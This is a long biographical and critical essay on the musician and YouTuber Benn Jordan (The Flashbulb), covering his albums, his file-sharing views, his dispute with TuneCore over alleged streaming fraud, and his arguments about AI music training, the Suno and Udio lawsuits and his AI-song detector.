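# Benn Jordan: musician, music-technology YouTuber and critic of AI

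## His music: The Flashbulb, other names and work for hire

Benn Jordan is an electronic musician and composer from Chicago. He has released records since the 1990s, most of them as The Flashbulb, and runs a YouTube channel about sound, the music business and technology. People listen to him on artificial intelligence because he has spent decades earning a living from recordings, which AI music generators are trained on, and because by 2017 he was training neural networks on sound for his own albums.

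Much of his criticism concerns generative music models, such as Suno's or Udio's, which produce audio from a text prompt or other input. These models learn from recordings, called training data, and musicians dispute whether companies may use their work this way without asking. A distributor, such as TuneCore, delivers an artist's recordings to streaming services and passes on the royalties. Independent musicians can hardly avoid paying one because, as Jordan complained to the vinyl company Diggers Factory, the big online stores don't deal with artists directly.

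### Jazz at home, acid house on the radio

Sources agree that Jordan grew up on Chicago's South Side but differ on when and where he was born. IMDb's *Benn Jordan* gives 28 October 1978 in London, while most biographies give the same day in 1979 in West Englewood, on the South Side. Headphone Commute's *Conversations with Benn Jordan* (2008) gave his age as 29 that February, which fits 1978. In a 2022 interview with Antares, the company behind the pitch-correction software Auto-Tune, he said he was 42, which fits 1979. I think 1979 is more likely, because Jordan gave the second age himself, while the Headphone Commute interviewer worked from notes without a recorder. He may have been born outside Chicago, since Headphone Commute says he moved to the South Side at a young age.

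Jordan told South Side Weekly in 2017 that the Chicago radio station B96 used to play acid house mixes on Friday nights that ran for three or four hours without advertisements. Acid house is a Chicago dance style in which a squelching bass synthesizer, usually the Roland TB-303, plays over a steady four-beat pulse. At home he heard jazz. In These Days' *Meet The Flashbulb, Chicago's Wild, Prolific & Under-The-Radar Musician*, he traced his style to acid house and jazz, opposites that in his view "don't mix together well at all".

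Jordan had no teacher. He is left-handed, so he turned a right-handed guitar over and learned to play it with the strings upside down, which nobody pointed out for four or five years. His sense of rhythm came from the jazz drummer Buddy Rich, whom he first saw in a drum battle on *The Muppet Show*. As a teenager he played in a band, found the others less driven than he was, and replaced them with a drum machine, the Boss DR-660, on which he tried to recreate Rich's playing. In the 2024 My Forever Studio podcast episode *Benn Jordan’s concrete cabin is a low-key science lab*, he said he recorded the results by swapping tapes in a karaoke machine because he couldn't afford a four-track recorder. According to MusicTech's *The Flashbulb Interview*, however, a four-track was the first gear he bought, with money from recyclables he had picked out of the neighbours' rubbish, so perhaps he used the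 karaoke machine before then.

The drum machine mattered more than the recorder. It let him place hits one step at a time and divide the steps until, by his account, a single sixteenth note held a couple of hundred hits. At 120 beats a minute, a sixteenth note lasts an eighth of a second, so two hundred hits come at 1,600 a second, which the ear hears as a pitch instead of a rhythm. Drums programmed this way can slide from a beat into a tone and back, an effect common in the music he became known for.

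That music is IDM, short for "intelligent dance music": electronic music with intricate rhythms, made more for listening than for dancing. Its best-known artists in the 1990s were British, especially Aphex Twin and Squarepusher, and the press used to call Jordan a sort of Squarepusher cover band. Paul Simpson's biography of him on Myspace lists both as early influences. But Jordan told Antares that Nine Inch Nails drew him to electronic music and that he was already making it when he discovered the British artists. On My Forever Studio he said he sounded like Squarepusher because both drew on Buddy Rich, Jaco Pastorius's fretless bass and old Roland machines, though he granted that Squarepusher's records influenced his own music once he had heard them. Musicians may overstate their own originality, so his account calls for some caution, but he has told it consistently.

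### Thirteen names

The start of Jordan's career depends largely on which releases are counted. Discographies list a 1994 record under the name 66x, released when he was about fourteen, followed by an album under his own name in 1996 and a first Flashbulb EP in 1998. MusicTech and Headphone Commute both start with *M³* (2000), the first full-length Flashbulb album.

*M³* had 24 tracks and found its audience through message boards and file-sharing services, according to Simpson. A year later Jordan admitted that he had made "Finnlebuk", a hoax track that had circulated online as a leak from Aphex Twin's next album. People believed it, which is decent evidence of how well he had mastered the style. In 2002 Aphex Twin's label, Rephlex, released a Flashbulb remix.

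Antares counts thirteen names under which Jordan has released music, most of them short-lived. He uses Acidwolf, Human Action Network and FlexE for retro acid, the music of Friday-night radio in his childhood. FlexE is the most relaxed of the three. He uses his own name for film and planetarium scores and for some quieter, more classical albums such as *Pale Blue Dot* (2008). He releases everything else as The Flashbulb, the only one of the names with no fixed style.

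### From *Kirlian Selections* to *Papillon*

*Kirlian Selections* (2005) is a good place to hear the early Flashbulb. It has a lot of breakcore in it, a fast, abrasive electronic style that musicians build from chopped-up drum recordings. Pittsburgh City Paper's *The Flashbulb* (2006) described spare acoustic guitar against stuttering beats, and resonant piano chords that give way to drum breaks at 200 beats a minute with a sitar on top. Simpson calls it Jordan's first album made entirely in a professional studio. That is probably wrong. Jordan says he made and mastered it on Logitech computer speakers, the sort that sit on a desk, and City Paper, writing months after the release, found most of his equipment crammed into a small bedroom where he had at times slept with his head in a bass drum. (Simpson also dates the album to 2015, clearly a slip, since it comes between records from 2004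 and 2006.)

Jordan was already trying other styles on *Réunion*, from the same year, which leans towards slow funk and jazz fusion. He made a bigger change with *Soundtrack to a Vacant Life*, which discographies date to 2007 or 2008. He released it on his own label, Alphabasic, partly by uploading it to file-sharing networks himself. The album tells his life story in 31 mostly instrumental tracks, none longer than about three minutes, and contains no breakcore. He told Headphone Commute that he wanted something "geared less for the dance floor and more for a car ride" or headphones. The interviewer heard flamenco guitar, African drums and sitar over field recordings, and would have classified the album as modern classical. South Side Weekly later wrote of its "house-music vibe", which is hard to reconcile with these descriptions.

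Jordan's later albums moved back and forth between styles rather than steadily away from fast drums. *Arboreal* (2010) blended jazz, IDM, ambient music and rock. *Hardscrabble* (2012), whose title is an old name for part of the Chicago neighbourhood of Bridgeport, returned to hard electronic music. In 2014 he released *Solar One*, a single ambient piece of about an hour, and in 2015 an album of solo piano.

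By then Jordan could release what he wanted, because he owned his label and had bought back the rights to his older music. He told These Days that labels had pigeonholed him early on, and that after one moderately successful breakcore record he couldn't offer the same people a piano album. Many listeners still wanted him to repeat himself. Before one release they told him they hoped for another *Arboreal* or another *Soundtrack to a Vacant Life*, and he found it strange that anyone would ask an artist for something they had already heard.

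For a while he seemed ready to give up albums. In the Diggers Factory interview, he compared the album to a tombstone because its maker can never revise it, and by 2022 he was posting new music to a page that he updated continually, like software. For a time he also finished songs and deleted them the same day. But in 2025 he released a regular album, *Papillon*. Critics have paid it little attention. In Sputnikmusic's *The Flashbulb Papillon* (2025), a listener who suspected he was the last person on the site still following Jordan found it more scattered than the earlier records, full of grief, and in places as joyous as anything Jordan had done. This is only one fan's opinion, though Jordan had apparently admitted to the scatter himself.

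### How he makes it

Jordan programmed his drums mainly on a Roland hardware sequencer until 2004, when he moved to FL Studio, a music program that many professionals regarded as a toy. He thinks listeners can hear the change because the music "went completely crazy". He values the program for its piano roll, a grid on which he can draw each note by hand. While most electronic producers loop a pattern of a few bars, Jordan writes from the first note through to the end and copies as little as he can, so that the drums can change in every bar. He told Image-Line, the maker of FL Studio, in the interview *Benn Jordan (The Flashbulb)* that he plays some drum parts on an electronic kit and then tidies them up on the grid.

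Jordan uses the guitar both as an ordinary instrument and to control synthesizers. His main touring guitar is a second-hand Schecter that a friend at a music shop offered him around 2001 because nobody there knew how to work its MIDI pickup. MIDI is the standard digital language that lets one instrument control another. The pickup has a separate sensor for each string, and the attached electronics detect which note he is playing and pass it to a synthesizer, so his phrasing can come out as a flute or an organ. It is unclear how much MIDI guitar is on his records. He told Image-Line that nearly all his synthesizer melodies came from a MIDI guitar or a piano keyboard, and in 2024 he said he used the MIDI guitar mostly on stage and sparingly on albums.

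Combining acoustic and electronic instruments creates tuning problems. A guitarist who presses a string slightly imprecisely may be one or two cents (hundredths of a semitone) out of tune. That sounds fine among other acoustic instruments, but Jordan finds that it can ruin a mix alongside a perfectly tuned synthesizer, so he uses software to correct the pitch of violins and cellos.

He plays most of the parts himself. On *Soundtrack to a Vacant Life*, which he recorded at home, he played guitar, bass, piano, drums, oud, kalimba and other instruments. The main exception is the violinist Greg Hirte, who became the first outside musician on a Flashbulb album with *Red Extensions of Me* (2004). Hirte returned for *Soundtrack to a Vacant Life* and astonished Jordan by getting his parts right on the first take. For the horns on *Piety of Ashes* (2017), MusicTech quotes Jordan as saying that he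 rented "a trumpet player" and a saxophone player, but also that the reed cut up his own lips, so he may well have rented the instruments and played them himself.

*Piety of Ashes* also brought machine learning into his music. Its first sound is an effect he made with a neural network. He gave the program a piece of recorded music and a short sound, such as the echo of a room, and it learned from both and generated something new. Ordinary reverb spreads a sound out in time, which can make it muddy. His effect produced a spacious background tone that contained only frequencies already in the recording, so it stayed in key. He had believed he was the first to put audio through such networks until Google released Magenta, its own music project. In the same interview he predicted, and looked forward to, software that would learn from as much violin playing as anyone could feed it and reproduce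 the instrument almost perfectly, though neither he nor the interviewer asked whose playing it would use.

### Work for hire

His most widely heard piece of music accompanies "Evolution", a 74-second film that the soap brand Dove put online in October 2006. In the film, which millions watched, make-up artists and a photo retoucher turn an ordinary-looking woman into a billboard model. The trade magazine SHOOT identified the music as "Passage D (Vapor Remix)", a Flashbulb track reworked by Vapor, a Toronto company that licenses music for film and television. The original was already on *Kirlian Selections*, the album Jordan says he mastered on desk speakers, so he didn't write it for Dove. He was still working with Vapor in 2008.

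The film won the Grand Prix at the Cannes Lions, an advertising festival, and Cannes Lions' *Dove Self Esteem Fund* (2007) lists the prize under the agency Ogilvy & Mather and Dove's owner, Unilever. Some accounts wrongly say that Jordan won the Grand Prix at the Cannes Film Festival, which is held in the same town. Accounts that give him a grand prize for best use of music at the London International Awards are also doubtful. SHOOT reported in November 2007 that "Evolution" won two grand prizes there, one for television and cinema and one for digital media. The golds it mentions for sound design and original music went to advertisements for Skoda and Mini. A nomination for the use of his track is quite possible. The One Show (2007), another advertising award, gave the film a Gold Pencil and credited the music and sound to Vapor alone.

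Jordan has also scored short films, including *The Nail* (2006). Biographies credit him with sound logos (the few notes that identify a brand) for Dove and Verizon. On scoring jobs, he hid his use of FL Studio because other people's studios used Pro Tools, the expensive industry standard, and he worried that nobody would hire him again if they found out.

Jordan's planetarium work is credited to him and much easier to verify. Chicago's Adler Planetarium commissioned *The Universe* from him in 2012 for an exhibit on the history of the cosmos. He was both composer and sound designer for the sky show *Cosmic Wonder* (2013), according to Adler Planetarium's *Experience the Night Sky Like Never Before at the Adler*. The show moved from the night sky over Yosemite to an eighteenth-century observatory in Jaipur and then to distant galaxies seen by the Hubble telescope, under a dome with what the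 planetarium called the world's largest single digital image. He scored a third production, *Planet Nine*, in 2016.

Jordan describes all this as a service, which he keeps apart from his art. He said on My Forever Studio that The Flashbulb is "the sacred thing that never touches sponsorships", and he turned down an offer from Dolby to mix a Flashbulb album in its surround format and praise the result on camera. He took the idea partly from his friend Charlie Cooper of the duo Telefon Tel Aviv, who kept waiting tables at the height of the group's success so that he would never need to write a hit. "Passage D" doesn't fit this separation neatly, because it was a Flashbulb track that helped promote Dove. Licensing a finished piece is arguably different from writing to order or lending a sponsor the name, and he seems to draw the line roughly there. Still, the separation was looser in 2006 than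 he made it sound in 2024.

Jordan told These Days that advertising work paid for the rights to his old records, which gave him independence from labels. By the time of *Piety of Ashes*, he had stopped composing for advertisements and taken two years off from concerts to make the album, though he didn't expect it to earn back what he had spent.

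## The music business: file sharing, streaming and the YouTube channel

Sublight Records, which had released Jordan's *Kirlian Selections* and two other Flashbulb albums, announced in June 2007 that it was shutting down. Instead of signing with another label, Jordan bought back the licences to his old records and released *Soundtrack to a Vacant Life* on his own label, Alphabasic, a name he had used for small releases since 2000. Most of his arguments about the music business since then reflect the view that the companies between musicians and listeners harm musicians more than people who copy records without paying do.

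### A free album with a note inside

On release day Jordan uploaded the album to file-sharing sites himself. He included a small web page that told downloaders he was relaxed about copying and showed them how to pay him if they wanted to. By some accounts it became the most downloaded album on several file-sharing networks.

In early 2008, Jordan found one of his albums on sale on iTunes, though nobody had told him about it or paid him. In response, he shared all his music for free over BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another. *Artist Can’t Get Pirated Music Off iTunes, Google and Microsoft Stores*, an article from the file-sharing news site TorrentFreak that VintageTorrie reposted on a forum, later counted him among the first artists to revolt publicly against Apple. It is unclear who kept the money from the iTunes sales. Apple normally pays the label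 or distributor that supplies a recording, so it may well have paid someone other than Jordan.

More than four years after the iTunes row, an unknown musician called Inventor put Jordan's most popular track on sale in nearly every digital shop as a "remix", with only some birdsong added. Jordan sued, and asked iTunes, Google, Microsoft, Spotify and several other shops to take the track down. They either didn't reply or told him they were working on it. Google had sent him copyright warnings over the same song on his own YouTube page, and sent another a week after he proved that he owned it. He estimated that these companies had made six figures from his music, yet said there was "not one person I can contact to resolve a simple issue".

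Giving an album away can be reconciled with suing over a single track. A fan who copies a record may still pay for it later, and Jordan had told fans how to do so. But Inventor was charging for Jordan's work, and the shops earned money on every sale.

### The 2010 argument about copyright

On Christmas Eve 2010, TorrentFreak published Jordan's fullest statement on copyright. He called file trading "a peephole to a much larger picture", in which copyright holds information to ransom. He said this stifles art in music, but in literature and education it is "a weapon of class warfare", because poor people stay less educated when knowledge has a price. He also worried that if everyone bought books from Amazon and albums from iTunes, any book or album those companies refused to carry would in effect disappear. He saw file sharing as a way round them.

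Readers quoted their favourite lines in the comments, which the spam blog *why internet marketing* (2011) later copied. Several admired "Money is pretty insignificant in the face of immortality", Jordan's response to the thought of hundreds of thousands of people downloading an album for free. Others argued with him, including one who thought that Apple's formatting rules kept the shop usable on every device, and that musicians had never before been able to reach millions of listeners so directly. Another, who doubted that touring could replace record sales, asked why music should be free when paintings aren't. A third accused Jordan of attacking Apple while selling through it. His reason for staying was that many of his listeners wouldn't know how else to get his music onto an iPod. This sounds like an excuse, but it also fairly describes the dependence he was complaining about.

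His argument works better for textbooks than for albums, because a student who can't afford a textbook may miss part of an education. Somebody who can't afford a Flashbulb album can listen to something else. Recordings also cost money to make, even if copying them costs nothing.

Jordan's evidence that free copying pays came mainly from his own career. He said that as more people pirated his music, more of them bought CDs, sent donations and came to shows. Piracy may have helped, but a musician who is becoming better known will have more pirates and more customers anyway, whether or not the pirates become customers. Jordan also had income from music for advertisements, which most musicians don't.

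The wider evidence from those years is mixed. TorrentFreak had argued in 2008 that donations don't work for most artists, citing Nine Inch Nails, who had made $1.6 million, as the exception. Techdirt's *Once Again, Give It Away And Pray Isn't A Business Model* (2008) replied that the band had used free music to attract fans and then sold them scarce goods, without relying on donations. Jordan's mixture of CDs, concerts and donations was closer to this than his note to downloaders suggests. According to NC State's *BitTorrent Inc* (2012), research featuring the university's economist Robert Hammond suggested that unauthorised sharing over BitTorrent might not hurt music sales. But some musicians can lose sales even if overall sales don't fall. Michal Matlak, who records as The Analog Roland Orchestra, complained in a comment reported by Synthtopia that somebody had uploaded his record *Home*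 a week after its release, when it hadn't covered its production costs. He thought such uploads especially hurt small labels and artists.

Matlak and Jordan were both electronic musicians with small labels, but Jordan had chosen to give his album away. He picked the day and put his own payment page in the download. His success shows that free release can work for a musician who wants it, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when a musician's work is released free against their wishes.

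### From gear reviews to investigations

Jordan opened his YouTube channel in August 2017 and reviewed synthesizers and effects pedals under the name Benn and Gear. A Verge profile, *Benn Jordan longs for the days of tech that didn’t spy on you*, describes his gradual move towards investigating science and technology. He later turned the enterprise into a nonprofit. By February 2024 he had given up gear videos and reviews, blaming a "super toxic" community.

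Jordan kept his audience after the change. The channel had 650,000 subscribers on 18 July 2025, nearly 4 per cent more than a month earlier, according to vidIQ's *Benn Jordan YouTube Channel Stats* (2025). By then he had posted 252 videos, with 45 million views in total. vidIQ, which sells tools to YouTubers, estimated that the channel earned only $1,700 to $5,000 a month, though outside estimates of this kind are rough.

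TheTVDB (2025) lists ten videos by Jordan for January to October 2025. Their subjects include the effect of sound on plants, the profits in hearing loss, acoustic spying, infrasound (sound too low for people to hear), AI music and police cameras. In one, he stored a picture in a bird's song. Judging by their titles, none of the ten is a gear review.

One of his earlier videos outside music, from 2020, covered long-range acoustic devices, powerful loudspeakers that police can use to address a crowd or drive it back. On 5 June, during that summer's protests against police violence, he wrote that somebody, whom he didn't name, had formally threatened to sue him over the video and related posts. He had a lawyer and intended to defend himself, but the threat limited how he could discuss the technology.

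The economics of the music industry became another of Jordan's regular subjects. He has some experience of it beyond his own releases. The AI voice company Voice-Swap made him its creative director, and its staff page, *Meet Our Team*, mentions that he consulted for Bandcamp, a shop where musicians sell directly to fans. The page gives no dates or details of the consulting.

His main target was Spotify, in videos such as *How Money Laundering W/ Spotify Works* and *Why Spotify Will Ultimately Fail*. He mainly criticised streaming for replacing record sales. A listener who bought a record kept it, and the musician knew who had sold it, whereas a subscriber pays every month for access that a company can withdraw, even to music already downloaded to a phone. In 2024 he said the industry was so broken that it could no longer provide "the simple transaction it spent billions of dollars trying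 to replace". That year he also discussed "subsidized streaming" on Ari Herstand's podcast, in the episode *All His Music Got Removed From Spotify*. He presumably meant subscriptions that investors kept cheap while Spotify lost money. His prediction that Spotify would fail looks weaker now, since the company made its first full-year profit in 2024, but his point about access doesn't depend on that prediction.

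Jordan's suspicion of middlemen has led him to make a serious mistake at least once. In December 2021 he accused Ian Urbina, a former New York Times reporter, of running a scam. Urbina had recruited hundreds of musicians, at first including Jordan, to make music connected with his reporting on crime at sea, and his label kept part of their royalties. *Fact-checking the Ian Urbina music royalties story*, a long newsletter investigation, found that this money was meant for Urbina's nonprofit, not Urbina himself. Jordan had doubted that the nonprofit was real, but confirming its tax-exempt status took the newsletter's writer about 90 seconds. Jordan had also misread a royalty statement as suggesting that the label kept 98 per cent, and he hadn't contacted Urbina before publishing.

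The musicians had a real grievance: many didn't know what they had earned, and Urbina apologised. The fact-check was also incomplete, because its writer never questioned the distributor that Urbina blamed for the missing payments. Even so, Jordan made serious errors about the nonprofit that he could have avoided with a phone call.

### Twenty-three albums

On Friday 9 February 2024 Jordan picked up his phone in the studio to check one of his soundtracks and couldn't find it. Dozens of listeners had already written to ask why he had removed all his music. It had gone from Spotify, Apple Music, Deezer, YouTube Music and almost everywhere else, and when he logged into TuneCore, his main distributor since 2007, he found that the company had taken down 23 albums. MusicTech's *Benn Jordan vs TuneCore* reproduces much of what followed. (It dates the discovery to 10 February, which was a Saturday.)

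TuneCore told Jordan that Spotify had found "abnormal streaming activity" on his releases and subtracted a large number of plays from his royalties. TuneCore had then carried out an "internal investigation", which it said confirmed the evidence. He was accused of artificial streaming, meaning plays generated by bots or paid schemes instead of by real listeners. Jordan denied any part in it and pointed out that he had made videos exposing the practice.

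Jordan asked to see the evidence. According to Boing Boing, he also asked TuneCore to restore the albums for 30 days so that he could move to another distributor without losing his playlists and play counts. Andreea Gleeson, then TuneCore's chief executive, replied on X that he would have to wait until Monday because the support staff didn't work weekends. Jordan answered that the person who deleted albums apparently did. Gleeson later agreed that TuneCore needed more weekend support, but the support team accused Jordan of fraud again when it contacted him. He met a lawyer in case he had to sue the company.

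Spotify denied telling TuneCore to remove the music. It said it had reported suspicious plays, and that TuneCore decided to take everything down from every service. Boing Boing took this statement from Ars Technica, a technology news site that had interviewed Jordan.

The documents Jordan gave MusicTech included an estimate that the removal could cost him $500,000. The actual loss would probably be smaller, though still large. He had earned over $400,000 in sales. Spread over his 17 years with TuneCore, that would be about $24,000 a year, so $500,000 would be more than twenty years' income. The 1.6 million listeners he cited were people who played his music over a year, and his figure for a single month was 300,000.

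While the albums were missing, Jordan offered his whole discography as a pay-what-you-want download and told anyone who was broke to pay the minimum. He had made much the same offer to downloaders of *Soundtrack to a Vacant Life*. In March he released a video about the affair; TheTVDB's *Spotify's Phony War On Bots* (2025) dates the video to the 17th. MusicTech and Boing Boing had stopped covering the story by then, before his music came back.

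### Fraud, fines and false alarms

TuneCore and Spotify have good reason to act against artificial streaming. Spotify sets aside part of its revenue and divides it mostly by each recording's share of all plays, so if bots account for one play in a hundred, they take about one per cent of that money from everybody else. Bousquet recounts in *Spotify*, an episode of the podcast *How Hacks Happen*, that the musician Michael Smith used thousands of bots to play AI-generated songs and earned millions in royalties before the authorities caught him. Venable argues in *Openness Must Be Paired With Quality, Provenance, and Anti-Abuse Systems* (2026) that AI makes the problem worse because a fraudster can now upload tracks in bulk under thousands of artist names.

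Distributors also face the opposite complaint, that they check too little. Michigan Public (2025) reported that services such as TuneCore often pass songs on without any authentication, which lets people upload AI imitations of real artists. A distributor that ignored Spotify's warnings would encourage more such uploads.

Spotify's warnings concern a recording and don't establish who paid for the fake plays. A Spotify executive, Jen Masset, told Hypebot (2022) that the company reports artificial streams to its partners every month and can withhold royalties or remove tracks. Some services also fine the distributor. Two Story Melody's *Remember when Spotify announced all those changes to their royalty systems?* explains that, to avoid losing money to fines, distributors pass them on to the artist, restrict the artist's account or take down the catalogue. A distributor may have to pay if it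 keeps a cheat, whereas expelling an honest musician loses it only one small customer.

TuneCore now tells artists that they can receive artificial streams without doing anything wrong, for example when a stranger adds a song to a fraudulent playlist. It advises them to watch for unfamiliar playlists and sudden jumps in plays. That is sensible advice for a new band, but Jordan's music was on more than 300,000 active playlists, and he couldn't have checked them all.

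Other musicians' cases suggest that this does happen. The Toronto band Beams lost an album in 2024 after a playlist company called Chartmob added one of their songs for a reported 12 hours, apparently hoping to win them as customers. They got the album back months later (Hudson, 2024, *Beams' Album Back Online After Being Banned Due to AI Playlister*). In August 2025 the country singer Grayson Jenkins lost an eight-year-old album the day after he received a notice from TuneCore. He was paying for a membership that promised 24-hour customer service, but could find nobody to talk to about the accusation. Anna Wescoat, another TuneCore customer, lost an album that cost her more than $10,000 to make, and paid $15 to have it taken down.

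TuneCore told artists in this position that it would not reinstate their albums. But Saving Country Music's *Grayson Jenkins, Anna Wescoat Latest Victims of Bogus Streaming Fraud Claims* found that albums by the Piedmont Boys and Cam Pierce returned after the site covered their cases and fans complained. A county council chairman who wrote to TuneCore on the Piedmont Boys' behalf got a personal reply from one of its lawyers. Pierce's distributor was CD Baby, so the problem isn't confined to TuneCore.

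These cases show that "permanent" removals could be reversed, and that publicity sometimes worked where the ordinary complaints process had failed. We can't use them to estimate how often the companies accuse the wrong person, because musicians who did buy fake plays have little reason to call a journalist.

Jordan suspected that TuneCore had punished him for criticising Spotify, though he never ruled out negligence. Negligence seems much more likely, because Jenkins and Wescoat lost their albums in much the same way and weren't known as critics of Spotify.

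## Generative AI music: consent, detection and data poisoning

When TuneCore took down his albums in February 2024, Jordan had been working since September 2023 as creative director of Voice-Swap, an AI company whose software makes a recording of one singer sound like another. McGlynn (2023) announced the appointment on the company's blog in *Watch Benn Jordan's new video on AI and Voice-Swap*, along with a video in which Jordan discussed AI voices and featured the product. Jordan objects to companies that train on recordings without asking or paying, and to people who pass the results off as human work, but not to AI music tools as such.

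### Consent and payment

In Marketplace's *How one musician fights back against AI training* (2025), Jordan said that AI companies should pay the artists whose music they train on, even though he didn't think AI music was much competition in quality. There is a good case for this, because other people spent money and years of practice making the recordings that a model such as Suno's is trained on. Suno charges its users, who can upload the results to streaming services and earn royalties from the same pool as the musicians. A musician can therefore lose income to a product made partly from their own work, even if hardly anyone prefers the AI songs.

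The copying was also deliberate. Hacked source code from Suno listed YouTube Music, Deezer and the lyrics site Genius among the platforms the company had scraped, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Symphonic partners with ArtyShield to give artists tools that protect their music*.

Jordan presents Voice-Swap as evidence that an AI company can ask singers for permission before using their voices. On his list of ventures, he writes that its singers decide who may use their voices and that they collect royalties. freemedia's *The Fight to Protect Music in the Age of AI* (2025), a blog post retelling one of his videos, reports that the company has 150,000 users and no venture capital, and that its singers earn more from their AI voices than from Spotify. These claims apparently come from Jordan, who was promoting the company. Spotify also pays most singers very little, so the comparison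 doesn't show that Voice-Swap pays them well.

The terms also depend on the singer. According to Voice-Swap's (2025) slides for the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, featured artists are paid according to usage and have a say over commercial releases. Session singers apparently sell their voices in a buyout, without credit. They consent to this but get no share of what the voice earns later.

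Jordan calls himself a cofounder of Voice-Swap, but the company gives that title only to Nico Pellerin and Dan Stein, the producer known as DJ Fresh. Either way, Jordan has a commercial interest in the argument, because a company that already pays for its data would gain on its rivals if unlicensed training became illegal or expensive.

Jordan is less strict about other people's training data than his campaign suggests. Viewers had repeatedly accused him of using AI artwork, in one case because of a font, and he responded in October 2026 in *Not Everything is AI Art*. He said he couldn't remember ever doing so on purpose, though he had used a couple of licensed images without noticing they were AI-generated. He added that if generative AI could help him explain something complicated, the value of education would outweigh "the stigma of prior training data or electricity usage". He avoids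 it mainly because it doesn't save him time. He is picky about how an animation moves and finds it easier to adjust the movement by hand than to describe it to a model.

This is hard to reconcile with a demand for consent. An illustrator whose drawings were used to train an image model without permission has the same complaint as a musician whose songs were used to train Suno. A teacher who uses such a model may be paying the company that built it, though Jordan could argue that the teacher does less harm than the company.

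### A file sharer's objection

Jordan's older views are a bigger problem for his position. In 2010 he argued that copyright holds information to ransom, and he had already put his own albums on file-sharing networks. An AI company could fairly ask why its engineers shouldn't be as free to copy music as everyone else.

He can easily answer part of this, because he was never as tolerant of businesses. Suno charges for its product, so it looks more like Inventor, whom he sued for selling his track, than like a fan with no money.

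That explains why he wants AI companies to pay, but it is harder to explain why he also wants musicians to be able to refuse. Their power to refuse comes from copyright, and in 2010 Jordan was attacking owners' power to keep work from people. Someone who still held that view might let companies train on anything for a standard fee, much as radio stations pay to broadcast songs without asking each songwriter.

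Jordan may have come closest to an answer when he told Marketplace that the AI industry had somehow "gotten away with it", and that "that disparity is what drives me the most". He probably meant that record companies had sued ordinary people for copying songs, while AI companies copied far more and attracted investors. A critic of copyright can consistently object to its being enforced only against the weak. But Jordan didn't mention his file-sharing days in the published part of that interview or in the October 2026 post, though he may have done so elsewhere.

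### Fair use and the lawsuits

AI companies say they are allowed to train on copyrighted work without paying, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *AI Music is Everywhere. Is it Legal?* (2025). In the United States they rely on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. They argue that a model learns general patterns from recordings, as a young musician does, and uses them to make new songs, and that the copies made for training never reach the public.

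The comparison has some force, since Jordan learned rhythm by imitating Buddy Rich and nobody thinks he owed Rich a fee. But Jordan couldn't then produce thousands of finished tracks a day. American courts also consider whether the copying harms the market for the original, and Jordan's low opinion of AI music slightly helps the companies on that point. A stronger argument for his side is that even mediocre songs, in large enough numbers, take money from the shared royalty pool.

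Suno's founder, Mikey Shulman, also defends AI on the grounds that it lets people make music without years of practice. In a clip quoted by the music technology site CDM, he said most people don't enjoy most of the time they spend making music. According to freemedia, Jordan called this delusional. Yet Jordan built his own career on a drum machine that could play what he couldn't, and on software that professionals dismissed as a toy. Shulman's point about access deserves a better answer, though it doesn't excuse Suno from paying for its training data.

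The Recording Industry Association of America, which represents the major labels, announced lawsuits against Suno and Udio in June 2024, according to Michigan Public's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026). By February 2026 Suno had settled with Warner, and Udio had licensing agreements with Warner, Universal and Merlin, which represents independent labels. Sony had settled with neither company, and cases were continuing in Boston and New York, according to WBUR (2026). In August 2026 Michigan Public still described the legal fight as unresolved. Suno also faces claims in Europe, and in Canada from the songwriters' society SOCAN.

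The settlements don't automatically help somebody like Jordan, who owns his recordings and has no major label to negotiate for him. Udio also lost some users because of the settlements, many of them when the Universal deal stopped them from downloading songs they had made.

### A detector for AI songs

Jordan also demands that AI songs not pass as human, which depends on someone being able to tell the difference. In the summer of 2025, a band called The Velvet Sundown went viral before internet sleuths revealed that its music was AI-generated. D.C. Bar's *The Sound of AI* describes a less clear case, Xania Monet, a singer created by the poet Telisha Jones, who writes lyrics that Suno turns into music. Labeling those songs only "human" or "AI" would misdescribe them.

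In January 2025 Jordan announced a detector that looks for traces of audio compression. MP3s and streaming formats shrink a recording by discarding sound that most listeners won't miss. They can discard up to 80 per cent of the audio information, according to Music 3.0's *This Could Be The Algorithm That Frees Us From AI-Generated Music* (2025). AI companies trained their models largely on compressed files, so the music the models generate contains the same traces. Jordan kept the details secret so that the companies couldn't work around the detector.

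Jordan claimed that his detection program was 100 per cent accurate on songs from Suno, but accounts of the test differ. The audio company Rareform Audio wrote that the program had correctly identified 560 AI-generated songs. Music 3.0 described the 560 as Suno's top songs, which he had collected to see how many were earning money on streaming services. All but 11 were earning money, under the names of supposedly real artists. He may have used the same songs for both purposes.

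Even if he did test all 560 songs and missed none, the program could still miss about one AI song in 190. If it misses a share *p* of AI songs in general, its chance of catching all of 560 random ones is (1 − *p*)^560, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.5 per cent, or roughly 3/560. That miss rate would still be excellent, but Suno's most popular songs aren't a random sample of AI music, and they all come from one company.

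A perfect score on AI songs also doesn't measure false alarms, because a program that labelled every song as AI would get the same score. Deezer has said that 18 per cent of the songs uploaded to it are AI-generated. If a service received 100,000 songs in that proportion and wrongly flagged one per cent of the human ones, it would flag 820 human recordings. Jordan has himself been falsely accused, by TuneCore and by viewers who mistook his hired illustrator's drawings for AI. In the October post he called such attacks "far more hostile to artists than even the most exploitive AI model".

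*The AI Music Arms Race* (2025) studied detectors with a better mix of recordings: 20,000 tracks from Suno and Udio, and 10,000 from a dataset published in 2011, long before either company existed. If a detector raised no false alarms on 10,000 randomly chosen human tracks, its false-alarm rate would be below about 0.03 per cent, with the same 95 per cent confidence.

Other developers have found that detectors work best on music similar to their training data. Bordovský trained one on about 13,500 tracks, including songs from twelve AI generators. It was right about 96 per cent of the time on new songs from those generators, but it classified music from Lyria, which was not in its training data, as "100% human". It also failed on version 4 of Suno, although Bordovský had trained it on earlier and later versions. The maker of SubmitHub's *AI Song Checker* reported about 90 per cent accuracy,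 but warned that the program is less reliable when someone has mastered an AI track by hand or combined AI vocals with human instruments.

Jordan's method may work better on new generators, since it detects damage that many of them could share. But if record labels supply their uncompressed originals to Suno and Udio under the new licences, future models may no longer reproduce that damage, so the licensing he supports could make his detector less effective.

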